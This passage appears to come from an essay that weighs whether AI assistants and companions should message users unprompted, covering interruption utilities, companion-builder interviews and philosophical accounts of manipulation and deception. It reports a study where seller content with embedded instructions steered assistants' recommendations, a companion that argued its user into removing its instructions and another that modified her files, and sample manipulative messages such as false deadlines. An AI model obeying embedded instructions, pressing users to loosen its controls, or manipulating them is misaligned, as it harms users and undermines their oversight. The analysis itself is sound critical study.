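Developers could measure benefit later and more directly, by checking whether the customer kept the new plan after a month or asking her whether she would want a similar alert again. Experiments on how people react to unrequested help can give better estimates of its downsides. The usual questionnaires may not be enough. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* that researchers have validated two of the most common ones only for systems that wait for the user to act. They add that evaluations often overlook timing and people's sense of control over actions they didn't request.

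Even with better measurement, someone would still have to decide what to measure. Horvitz's calculation uses values already assigned to the money that alerts save the customer and to the book they keep her from writing, so it can't show which should count for more.

### Who sets the weights

The developer usually decides how much an interruption matters, even though the user is the one interrupted. The same message can bother one person far more than another. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on notifications, cites a study in which some people didn't mind interruptions at work that others would have found very disruptive.

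An average gain across all users can hide a loss to some of them. Suppose every user has a 0.4 chance of wanting a message and B is 10 for everyone, but an unwanted message does 2 units of harm to half the users and 10 to the other half. The first half gains 2.8 per person on average and the second half loses 2.0. A company that looked only at the overall average would see a gain of 0.4 and send the message to everybody.

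Horvitz's LookOut partly addressed this by providing default values but letting users enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly. Few people would know what number to enter for an unwanted appointment. They could more easily say how many unnecessary alerts they would accept to get one they need, and the software could calculate the threshold from that. An answer of five gives 1/6, the threshold in the first example.

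People who think contact needs permission have a deeper objection, which would remain even if the assistant's estimates improved. Suppose the customer has told her assistant never to write during dinner, and it finds an offer she would almost certainly want that expires before dinner ends. If the assistant only weighs gains against losses, a large enough gain will justify ignoring her instruction. A defender of weighing can reply that overruling her is a harm and should be counted as a loss. That makes such cases rarer, but an offer could still be good enough to justify overruling her.

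Yang's design suggests a better reply. The user's rules determine which messages the assistant may send, and the assistant weighs benefit against interruption only to choose among those. The customer will miss an occasional good offer at dinner, but she can rely on her instruction without guessing how the assistant will value the next offer. She could still make an exception for emergencies in advance.

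### Several assistants and one person

A calculation that works for one assistant can fail when a person has several. In the worked example, the first five messages of the day are each worth sending, and together they bring the customer an expected gain of 1.2. If she has three assistants that each apply the rule correctly but can count only their own messages, each will send five. If her irritation grows with every message from any of them, the fifteen messages leave her worse off by 2.4.

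Horvitz and colleagues described a possible solution, an "attention manager" that would handle notifications from every source. It could count all fifteen messages, hold some back and combine others into a single alert. But each company would have a reason to label its own messages urgent, so the manager would have to assess urgency itself, as the researchers' Priorities system did by analysing the text of incoming emails. It would also need access to private messages from competing services. If a phone maker with its own assistant ran the manager, it might not treat its rivals' messages fairly.

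### Whose gain counts

Horvitz's rule compares the value to the user of acting and not acting. A company may also gain when she returns to its app, and it can add that gain to the calculation without telling her. Suppose it counts one extra point whenever a message brings her back, whether or not she wanted the message. B rises from 10 to 11 and C falls from 2 to 1, so the threshold drops from about 0.17 to about 0.08. The company would then send a message that she has a 0.1 chance of wanting, even though such a message leaves her worse off by 0.8 points on average.

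She could not detect this from the message itself. The company misapplied the rule, since Horvitz meant the utilities to be hers. But anyone who defends contact by its benefits has to be able to show whose benefits were counted. Some developers promise not to optimise for engagement. If they keep that promise, engagement is not one of the gains they count.

The gain can also go to a third party. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outside seller could make an otherwise honest assistant serve the seller's interests. The seller knew nothing about the user and could not change the assistant or the facts about the products. It controlled only some of the content that the assistant read about the seller's product. The researchers compared neutral content with content that included instructions for the assistant.

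The comparison used three test environments, with six language models playing the users and 144 cases for each combination of model, environment and condition. Users chose among three options in every case. The instructions raised the share of users who chose the seller's option by 77.4 percentage points on average in one environment, from 9.5% to 86.9%, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in the other two. The instructions were less effective when the seller's option was worse than the alternatives in quality and price, but still led some users to choose it.

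In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues let the assistant and the user talk for up to five exchanges about matters such as attending an event or taking on an unpaid task. In one pairing of models, full agreement to what the outside party wanted rose from two of 25 cases (8%) to six (24%). Because all the users in the study were simulated and every option in the main test met their basic requirements, the results can't show how often real people would give in, or whether they would accept something plainly unsuitable.

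The study shows why acceptance is a risky measure of benefit. The seller's instructions made simulated users accept the seller's option much more often, so a system that learned only from acceptance would treat the redirected suggestions as its best ones. To prevent this, a developer would have to let the assistant use a seller's content only as product information, never as instructions, and judge the assistant's suggestions by what the user gains.

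### Messages without a task

Horvitz's rule is easiest to apply when a message serves a definite goal, such as lowering a bill. A "thinking of you" message from a companion has no such goal, so it is unclear what B should measure. Yang's system makes the problem worse if the user turns on an option that limits how long the assistant may stay silent. Once that limit passes, the assistant must write as soon as the outside policy permits, even if it has nothing useful to report.

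A deadline alone can't make an interruption worthwhile under Horvitz's rule. A defender of the rule could include the harm of a long silence in the calculation, at least for someone who chose this setting. But that person may not think of the message as a benefit that has to outweigh the disruption.

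## The view that reaching out belongs to a relationship

Friends write to each other even when they have no practical reason to. They send a photo of a dog or ask how an interview went, without first working out whether the message justifies the interruption. Some people who build or live with AI companions think of a companion's messages in the same way. They would judge a message by whether it fits the relationship, and they don't expect it to save anyone time or money.

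*Resonant*, an open-source framework for building companions, distinguishes its agents from chatbots partly by their ability to reach out. It describes a typical agent as one that responds when asked, and its own agents as creating their own routines and setting their own triggers. This may matter because a person who had to start every conversation with a friend would begin to wonder whether the friend liked her. The user of a program that only answers is always in that person's position.

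A second argument appeals to autonomy. An adult who sets up software to greet her in the evening is arranging her life by her own values. People keep diaries and talk to their dogs without having to show a benefit. This argument is stronger than the comparison with friendship because it doesn't depend on whether an AI companion can be a friend.

A companion can answer at any hour without ever starting a conversation, so the claim that it must write first goes too far. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), emerging adults who dated AI companions said always-available support was a key reason they stayed. One would text the companion as soon as they finished studying for the evening.

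An AI companion can also take the initiative in a conversation that the user started. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed about 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Participants saw signs of agency when a companion chose its own name or disagreed with them. Some specified their companion's character through written instructions, but others preferred to discover it over time. Those who preferred to discover it would place little value on a message they had scripted themselves.

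### Ten women who built their own companions

As well as analysing code, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. They used public posts on a social media platform to find and invite people who seemed to have customised a companion and formed a lasting relationship with it. All ten were women, aged 19 to 37. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and three of those had relationships with several models or personas at once. The tenth called hers a friend and assistant. The relationships had lasted between three months and two years, and six of the women had no programming experience when they began.

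They ran their companions on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude. All ten kept files or databases that carried memories or a persona from one session to the next. Nine let the companion message them first, and seven used a heartbeat timer. Five had the system observe their activity or surroundings and pass what it found to the companion. Seven gave the companion somewhere to act or write without addressing them.

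One of these women, aged 26, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school, but she hadn't asked her companion to look into it. After a scheduled wake-up, the companion searched the school's website, and she thought it was trying to find out what had once drawn her there. She was moved that it had returned to something she herself had put aside. When the interviewers asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search, she said it didn't, because she had programmed only the waking, and "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

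She was right that nobody had told the model to look up the school. An interview can't settle whether a language model can decide anything. Another participant said she knew AI had no consciousness, but that her companion felt more like a being with a soul. Feng and colleagues relate such remarks to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means attributing aims to a system because this helps to make sense of what it does. People can do this even when they know exactly how the timer works.

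The school example also helps explain how a greeting that a woman schedules for herself can still be a greeting, even though it may seem more like an alarm clock. She can choose the occasion and leave the content open, just as someone can agree to a surprise party without knowing what her friends have planned.

The women in the study kept some limits on their companions. One required hers to ask before it paid for a takeaway. Another gave hers read-only access to files after it modified some on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. A third kept the right to intervene but deleted much of her companion's instructions at its "strong suggestion", after it had called them too controlling. Her case fits the argument from autonomy less well, because she gave the companion more freedom after it had argued for it.

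The sample was ten women from one platform, nine of them in romantic relationships with their agents, which is too narrow to show how most people would feel about such messages. People who post publicly about their companions are probably happier with them than average, and the researchers didn't verify the set-ups. The interviews do show that someone can understand how the messages are produced and still value them, so wanting them need not come from confusion about the technology.

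### A month with Day

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied 22 people, aged 20 to 54, who had not built their chatbot and didn't know how it worked. They created a companion called Day and instructed it to talk like a friend, refer to past conversations and present itself as human. The participants knew from the consent form that they were talking to an AI. On average, they used Day in nine sessions over about 26 days.

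Before each session, one language model read the full chat history and wrote a profile of the user, a list of shared memories and a set of goals for the conversation. A second model then used this plan to talk to the user. Day also followed one of two hidden strategies. It either pursued a subject in depth, even when the user tried to deflect it, or changed the subject readily and acted bored. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants encountered both.

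In the interviews that followed, participants first went through their own transcripts and then read excerpts from other people's chats. Yun and colleagues showed them the strategies, the profile and the goals only at the end, which let the researchers compare what people believed about Day before and after they saw how it worked.

Half the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, largely because it kept asking questions. The researchers interpreted the interviews as showing that Day's memory of earlier conversations was the strongest cue of agency, but they didn't compare Day with a version that had no memory. Learning about the hidden goals changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations, but 16 still credited Day with adapting to them. People also kept describing it as wanting things.

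Day spoke first only in chats that the user had opened, so the study doesn't show how people react to messages they didn't request. But one participant's comments suggest that someone can want a companion to reach out without wanting it to lead. She felt dragged along by Day's questions and wanted more control during the conversation, but she hoped Day would have more say over when conversations began and ended. After the reveal, 12 participants wanted controls of their own, such as a way to tell Day not to dig so deep when they were tired.

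### Contact a user arranges and contact a company sends

The argument from autonomy applies well to a woman who built the timer herself, but not to someone whose app writes to her because a company turned the feature on. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a feature that a company set on the service Nika AI. When a conversation passes fifty exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry that recounts it and describes the companion's feelings about it. Some users may enjoy these entries without having arranged for them.

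Many users fall somewhere in between. A person may download a companion app because she has heard that its characters write first, without knowing how often they write or why. The company could ask her at set-up whether she wants such messages and leave them off unless she says yes. That would offer her this kind of relationship without presuming that she wants it.

This brings the relationship view close to the view that contact needs permission. Friends seldom ask permission explicitly because they gain it gradually. Each reply makes the next message more welcome, and someone who hears nothing for weeks usually writes less. The comparison with friendship therefore supports restraint as well as contact. An app that sends another greeting because the last one went unanswered, as Miru does, breaks with the custom that is supposed to justify its messages.

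Even a companion that the user configured depends on the company behind the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some people in Lee and colleagues' study felt that the company had silenced their companions. Survey respondents rated how much various parties influenced their relationships, and their ratings for the company and the companion did not differ significantly. A user could arrange to hear from her companion every evening and then find, after an update she didn't choose, that the messages no longer sound like the companion.

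### Saying no to a greeting

Feng and colleagues point out that a user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message is not meant to help. Declining it may feel more like rebuffing the companion than turning off a feature. They inferred this from how the software works and did not test it in their interviews. The Day study offers some indirect support. One participant thought she had hurt Day's feelings and needed to make up for it, and another stopped trolling Day because he felt he was being mean to someone.

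A friend does nothing wrong by inviting us, even though turning her down can be awkward. The awkwardness is useful because she may really be disappointed, and it makes us treat her with care. If an AI companion has no feelings, the user's guilt about turning it down protects nobody and may lead the user to keep accepting unwanted messages. If it does have feelings, the company has made something whose comfort depends on a customer's attention, which hardly justifies the messages any better.

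A company can reduce this pressure by letting users turn off the messages in the settings, with no reply from the character. Users could then refuse contact without having to say no to it. This would matter most to the people who feel closest to their companions, since they are likely to find refusal hardest.

### Where the wish comes from

The argument from autonomy starts from what the user wants, but contact with the companion may have created that want. None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to form a romantic relationship with an AI. Some had started using one for job applications or creative writing. Several thought the relationship began when the chatbot suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", or called itself their boyfriend.

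*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experimental test of whether contact can create such wishes. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion, disclosed things about themselves and showed an interest in the user.

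After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking versions reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used colder ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Participants attended scheduled sessions, so the trials tested the chatbot's manner and not unrequested messages. They are still good evidence that repeated contact can create some of the demand for more.

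But human attachments also shape the wishes they satisfy. Nobody longs for a particular friend's messages before meeting her, and a parent's wish to hear from a child depends on the life they have shared. We don't call these wishes false because of how they arose. This is a good reply to the claim that a wish for messages is suspect merely because earlier messages produced it.

The reply doesn't show that every such wish is equally sound. Kirk and colleagues observe that excitement also fades in lasting human relationships, but that a healthy attachment deepens and brings benefits. In their trial, the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot were at first 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Over the month, sadness at the end of conversations rose and the feeling of being understood declined. People who used the warmer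 versions ended with no better emotional or social health than people who used the colder ones. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, although 45% came to both want it and like it more.

A friend may also make herself missed, but a company can try several styles of message on thousands of people and keep the one that brings most of them back. It would be fairer to ask whether the user would still want the messages if she knew how her wish for them had come about. The woman with the timer could answer because she had built the mechanism and knew what it did, but a customer of a commercial app could answer only if the company told her what its messages were for.

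Even if someone still wishes to be contacted after learning this, the wish is not permission. Suppose a woman turns off her AI companion's messages so that she can sleep better, then at eleven at night hopes one will come anyway. If the companion detected this and wrote to her, it would satisfy her wish by overruling her decision. Respecting her autonomy means following the decision, because she made it by acting on what she values.

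## When getting attention becomes manipulation or deception

Suppose a woman turns off her AI companion's messages, then finds herself hoping for one at eleven at night. Her decision and her hope conflict, and saying that the decision counts for more assumes a particular view of autonomy. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, and their views affect what they can find wrong with an unwanted message.

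### Two accounts of autonomy

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also wish not to act on the craving. Philosophers who follow Frankfurt hold that a person governs herself when she acts on motives she would endorse on reflection. Gerald Dworkin added that the reflection must be her own, so an endorsement that someone tricked her into doesn't count. John Christman argues that she also isn't governing herself when she acts on a desire that would feel alien to her if she learned how it arose.

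On the endorsement account, an unwanted message does harm through what it leads a person to do. Suppose the customer with the internet bill has set the evening aside for her book, but her phone buzzes and she spends forty minutes comparing internet plans. She followed an urge that she would disown the next morning. If she had only glanced at the phone and returned to her book, she would have acted on her own motives throughout. A defender of the account would then find little to object to, even if the phone had buzzed twenty times.

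Joseph Raz's account of autonomy could support an objection to the notifications themselves. He argued in the 1980s that an autonomous life requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. He imagined a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She may reason well and endorse everything she does, but she can think only about escape, so she has almost no chance to shape her life.

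A buzzing phone is not as bad as the animal that hunts the woman in Raz's example, but someone whose phone buzzes twenty times in an evening still loses part of the evening. Raz also objects to one person controlling how another chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) quotes his remark that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this view, a company that manipulates a customer wrongs her even if she ends up with an internet plan she likes.

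*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that, contrary to what many writers assume, a person can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates her, so researchers need evidence before they blame a technology for lost autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss also doubts that manipulation must reduce autonomy, because a manipulator usually relies on his target to make her own choice. She thinks courtship often involves a good deal of manipulation that nobody should mind. One reply is that a false belief reduces a person's autonomy by making it harder for her to reach her chosen ends, even if she made her own choice. Whoever is right, designers can't use a theory of autonomy to identify which messages are manipulative.

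### Influence that people don't notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. People can allow for an influence they can see, as most of us do with a salesman's friendliness.

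Deception is one way to hide an influence. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who gets a partner to clean the house by lying that the partner's mother is about to visit. But a manipulator can also hide an influence without creating false beliefs. An assistant could mention an absurdly expensive internet plan first, so that the plan it is promoting looks cheap. Every price would be correct, but the customer probably wouldn't notice that the order had affected her judgement.

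The best counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She sees exactly what he is doing, but she feels terrible and cancels. In another of Klenk's cases, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

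Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of a clumsy salesman, but Janice's father hides nothing, and the expert's knowledge of the method doesn't protect her from it. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If people could prevent manipulation by noticing it, governments might prefer to teach the public to be alert when they ought to restrain the companies.

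### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, and manipulation as trying to move any of a person's levers away from its ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones relevant to her situation. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters.

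People can manipulate others by telling the truth. In Noggle's example, Jill is worried about losing her job, and she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. If Jack mentions the possible layoffs so that she becomes anxious and gives in, he manipulates her without saying anything false, by drawing her attention to something irrelevant to the decision. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact can be manipulative too, as when a charity collector doesn't mention that most of the money goes to salaries and other overheads.

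According to the abstract of *Manipulative Actions*, a manipulator tries to give his victim beliefs, desires or emotions that are not ideal "as the manipulator sees it". By this standard, someone who sincerely thinks everyone should panic about inflation doesn't manipulate the people he alarms. That seems fair to people who are honestly mistaken, but the standard is hard to apply to software that may have no view of what its user ought to feel.

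Nagging is the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation requires false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. A teenager asks for a new phone every day until a parent buys one. The parent believes nothing false and feels no unsuitable emotion, but most people would call the teenager manipulative. An assistant that mentioned a cheaper internet plan every morning until the customer switched would be doing much the same thing.

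Noggle responded in 2025 with what he calls the Mistake Account, which says that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Mistakes include acting against one's own better judgement as well as holding a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. The account fits a parent who thinks the phone is a bad idea and buys it anyway. A parent who calmly decides that a quiet house is worth the price is a harder case, because that parent may not be making a mistake.

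### Pressure short of coercion

Some philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, as in nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place it between rational persuasion, which puts no pressure on a person, and coercion, which she can hardly resist. In one of their examples, a doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. An AI companion that acts hurt whenever its user ignores it fits this description closely, because the user feels bad if she doesn't answer.

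Not all manipulation involves pressure. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago, the standard example of a manipulator, plants a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, but he doesn't pressure Othello to believe anything. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Not all pressure is manipulative. An internet provider that charges a $5 late fee pressures its customers to pay on time, but few people would call a clearly stated fee manipulative. Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that pressure is manipulative when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness in the target. The fee wouldn't meet that definition, but pressure from an AI companion would if the companion had learned that its user can't bear to disappoint anyone and exploited that.

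### Influence that is careless about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses a method. Someone acts manipulatively if he wants another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method will reveal to her any reasons she has for it. This applies even if he knows that she has excellent reasons. By this definition, a father manipulates a small child when he gets her to eat vegetables by pretending that the spoon is an aeroplane, because the game doesn't show her why vegetables are worth eating. Klenk thinks such manipulation is often permissible, since he uses the word without moral judgement.

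Two companies could send the same message and only one of them would be manipulating. Suppose each company's AI assistant tells a customer that their internet bill has gone up. One company chose the wording to inform the customer. The other tested hundreds of versions, chose the one that got the most replies, and would have sent a misleading version if that had got more. An outsider could tell the companies apart only by seeing how each chose its wording.

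The definition doesn't deal well with a sender who cares about reasons selectively. A seller might make sure that every message gives the customer a real reason to buy his plan, but never mention a reason against it. He cares whether his method reveals reasons, so he doesn't seem to count as manipulative, although he may mislead her badly. Klenk could require concern for the reasons on both sides, but then most advertisements and many letters of recommendation would count as manipulative.

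### Deception, and a test that looks at effects

Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes a definition for AI systems that doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. A statement is deceptive on some question if it tends to move the listener further from the belief she would endorse under what Tarsney calls semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her away from the choice she would endorse under those conditions.

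Conditions are semi-ideal when a person has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly create for real people, so that nobody has to decide what is rational or good for them.

Suppose the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that her provider will raise its price again within a year, but would say 50% after spending an afternoon with the provider's public price history. A message that raises her estimate to 60% makes it more accurate by that standard, but one that raises it to 80% is deceptive because it leaves her further from 50% than she was before, even though it moved her in the right direction. A true sentence such as "prices can go up at any moment" could mislead her in this way.

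Tarsney wants to hold AI to a stricter standard than people. We let a lawyer say she is confident the jury will find her client innocent, because everyone expects lawyers to say this and discounts it. Small exaggerations matter more if an AI system can tailor them to each of a million listeners, or if people come to trust it as blindly as Tarsney says he trusts his navigation app.

A test based on effects misses bad methods that lead to good results. If an assistant shames the customer into a cheaper plan that she would have chosen on reflection, it has not manipulated her by Tarsney's definition. The test can also classify an honest sender's message as deceptive. If the provider misstates its own published price in an email and the assistant passes the figure on, the assistant's message is deceptive by this test, although the assistant's maker did nothing wrong. Tarsney might not mind this,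 because he is concerned with danger to the listener rather than blame.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Apart from Tarsney's, these definitions generally assume that the sender intends something. But a message may reach a customer without anyone having intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps the ones that increase some target, such as time spent on a platform. Suppose a company uses such an algorithm to test wordings written by a language model. The algorithm might settle on messages that mention a deadline, whether or not one exists, even though no employee wrote the deadline or asked for it.

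Saying that this isn't manipulation because it lacks intent would leave the customer no better off, and would let a company escape the charge by having software choose its wording. Some philosophers say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on whether an influence is accidental. The deadline would count as non-accidental because the algorithm kept it for its effect on people.

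Biologists face a similar problem with animals, since a moth with spots like an owl's eyes can scare off a bird without intending anything. *AI Deception* (2025) borrows from the study of animal signals and describes AI deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. The moth benefits by surviving, but it's unclear what would benefit a program that writes to people about their bills. Tarsney raises this difficulty for an earlier definition of this kind. In the deadline case, the company or the internet provider benefits.

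For commercial products, it makes most sense to look at the people who built the system. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get his way and be reckless about how he does it. Managers who set an algorithm to increase replies and never check how it does so fit that description. The description fits less well when a user has built her own companion and its model produces a guilt-inducing line she never asked for, because the only apparent designer is the person receiving the message. Tarsney's test still applies to the line, since it depends only on how the words tend to affect her.

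### Six messages about one bill

Suppose again that the customer's bill has risen from $60 to $75, and that the provider also sells a $62 plan with a two-year contract. Someone at the company that makes her assistant chooses one of these messages for its effect on her:

- A plain notice, sent at ten in the morning, that gives the old and new prices and the terms of the $62 plan.
- The same notice at 3 a.m., with a loud alarm that sounds once.
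- A teaser: "Something about your money, open to see."
- A false deadline: "The $62 plan closes in one hour," when it has no closing date.
- A claimed feeling: "I have been waiting for you all day," followed by the news about the bill.
- A timed offer that states the terms of the $62 plan truthfully, sent late on a Sunday because the system has worked out that she is tired and lonely and agrees to more things in that state.

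| Message | Hidden influence | Faulty belief, desire or emotion | Pressure | Careless influence | Manipulative by Tarsney's test | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3 a.m. alarm | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Teaser | No | Yes | Slight | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| False deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Claimed feeling | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
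| Timed offer | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Depends | No |

Under Tarsney's test, whether a message is manipulative depends on the choice it leads to. If the recipient would endorse that choice after seeing all the public information and taking her time, the message wasn't manipulative, regardless of how it influenced her.

#### The alarm

The same answers apply to the alarm as to the plain notice because both give her the same facts to decide with. Waking up isn't a decision, so although the noise gives her no reason to wake up, Klenk's definition would have to be stretched to cover it. The text she then reads states her reasons for changing plans as fully as it would have at ten. A siren that sounded like a smoke alarm would be different because it would make her believe for a few seconds that the house was on fire.

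The company may still wrong her by waking her. Waiting until eight would have cost her about ten cents, far less than the sleep is worth. People who believe in a right to attention would call the alarm a significant interference with that right. If it sounded every night, Raz could add that it was taking over her life. A company that checks only whether its messages are manipulative will overlook these objections.

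#### The teaser

The teaser creates a curiosity gap by hinting at news that the reader has to open the message to learn. She can see this, so the influence isn't hidden. But "something about your money" may make her think of fraud or an empty account, which is more worry than a $15 bill increase justifies. If she comes to think that fraud is likely, the message has also deceived her. The company had room to name the bill but left it out because vagueness gets more people to open the app.

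A bank might write the same words for a good reason, to keep a customer's finances off a screen that other people can see. Its message wouldn't then be careless in Klenk's sense, though it might worry her just as much. "A message about your internet bill" would protect her privacy nearly as well without worrying her.

#### The false deadline

False urgency makes people think they must decide sooner than they need to. The deadline deceives her and leaves her too little time to find out that it is false. Only Tarsney's test leaves any doubt about whether the deadline manipulates her, because she might have chosen the $62 plan anyway. Even if she would have, the message would still be deceptive by his definition.

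Telling her about a real deadline isn't false urgency, and an assistant that kept quiet about one would serve her badly. The case is harder if the provider really does close the offer after an hour, but only to hurry people. The message would then be true, and the deadline would be relevant to her choice. It is still hard to see the message as an honest attempt to give her reasons, since the provider created the deadline to stop her from looking for any.

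#### The claimed feeling

If a timer wakes an AI companion every six hours, its claim to have waited all day for a user is false whether or not AI systems can have feelings, because it wasn't waiting or doing anything else between wakings. Whether the claim deceives the user depends on what she believes. Someone who set the timer herself may read it like "yours sincerely" at the end of a letter, while a new customer may take it literally. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025) treats the belief that such systems are friends or therapists separately from the deception caused by misleading content such as deepfakes.

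*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) takes up Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", subtle influence that has become a normal part of using a technology and in which users themselves play a part. A woman might know that a program can't spend a day waiting and still feel guilty for keeping it waiting. Her guilt would not depend on a false belief, but it would be misplaced, because she let nobody down, and it would make the program's message harder to ignore.

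Whether the influence counts as hidden depends on what she would have to notice for it to count as open. She can probably tell that the line plays on her guilt, but not that the company kept it because it brought more people back.

#### The timed offer

The definitions differ most on the timed offer. Everything in it is true and she can refuse it without penalty, so it doesn't deceive or pressure her. But it fits the definition of hidden influence almost perfectly, because the company has found a weakness in how she makes decisions and is using it, and she can't easily find out why the offer came on Sunday night.

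Jack's trick with Jill is similar, except that Jack made Jill anxious, while this company only waited until the customer was lonely. If manipulating someone means putting a faulty state into her mind, the company has not manipulated the customer. But Noggle also counts temptation as manipulation, and tempting a person means trying to make her want something more than she thinks she has reason to. Suppose the customer believes she should compare plans first, because she may move house in the spring and would have to pay to leave a two-year contract. The company is tempting her if it expects her to sign anyway just to be done with it, but not if she has no such doubts.

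Choosing when to send a message can be manipulative, even though every message has to arrive at some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the fact that some messages will reach people when they are tired doesn't justify picking those moments on purpose.

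Tarsney's test doesn't fit this case well. If the customer reconsiders the contract on Monday, knowing every public fact, and still likes it, the offer passes. But the company's estimate of her mood isn't public, so the semi-ideal conditions don't include telling her about it. She might like the plan but still be furious about how the company sold it to her.

### Manipulation that someone may have good reason to use

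Very few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision seems justified on balance, though it would have been better to find another way. An AI companion might be able to do the same, but its maker would have to judge correctly, from messages alone, whether her considered wish was to leave or to go back.

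Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and those terms vary. On this view, a companion doesn't wrong a user by making her feel guilty whenever she skips a run if she asked it to and can call it off. A customer who asked an assistant to watch her bills didn't agree to be made to feel guilty, so the same tone would wrong her.

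Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation itself ever makes an act wrong. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates some other right. On her view, if the customer has a right to truthful information from a company she relies on, she could complain about the false deadline without defining manipulation. The timed offer is harder for Gibert to explain, because it's less obvious which right it violates.

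### What a designer has to decide

Barnhill suggests that people working on practical questions can often set aside defining manipulation, identify the feature of an influence that bothers them, and ask whether it is a problem. A company could already rule out false deadlines this way. To decide about the teaser and the timed offer, it would first have to take a position on several questions on which the definitions differ.

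A company checking its messages for manipulation needs to decide whether to examine only what a user buys or also what led her to open the message. A teaser affects whether she opens it, and the plan she then chooses may be a good one. If the company examines only purchases, it will approve any trick that gets people to look, as long as the offers are honest. If attention is worth protecting in itself, the company also has to judge how it got the user to open the message.

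It also has to specify whether using a weakness is as bad as creating one. If it is, the system shouldn't use a guess about someone's loneliness to choose when to sell to her. The same guess might still be a good reason to delay an offer until morning.

If manipulation has to be hidden, the company could fix the timed offer by adding "we sent this now because you tend to say yes late at night". Such a disclosure would help, since it would put many people off. But the advertising expert in Klenk's example fully understood the baby adverts and they still worked on her. If she was manipulated, explaining a method isn't enough, and the company has to stop using it.

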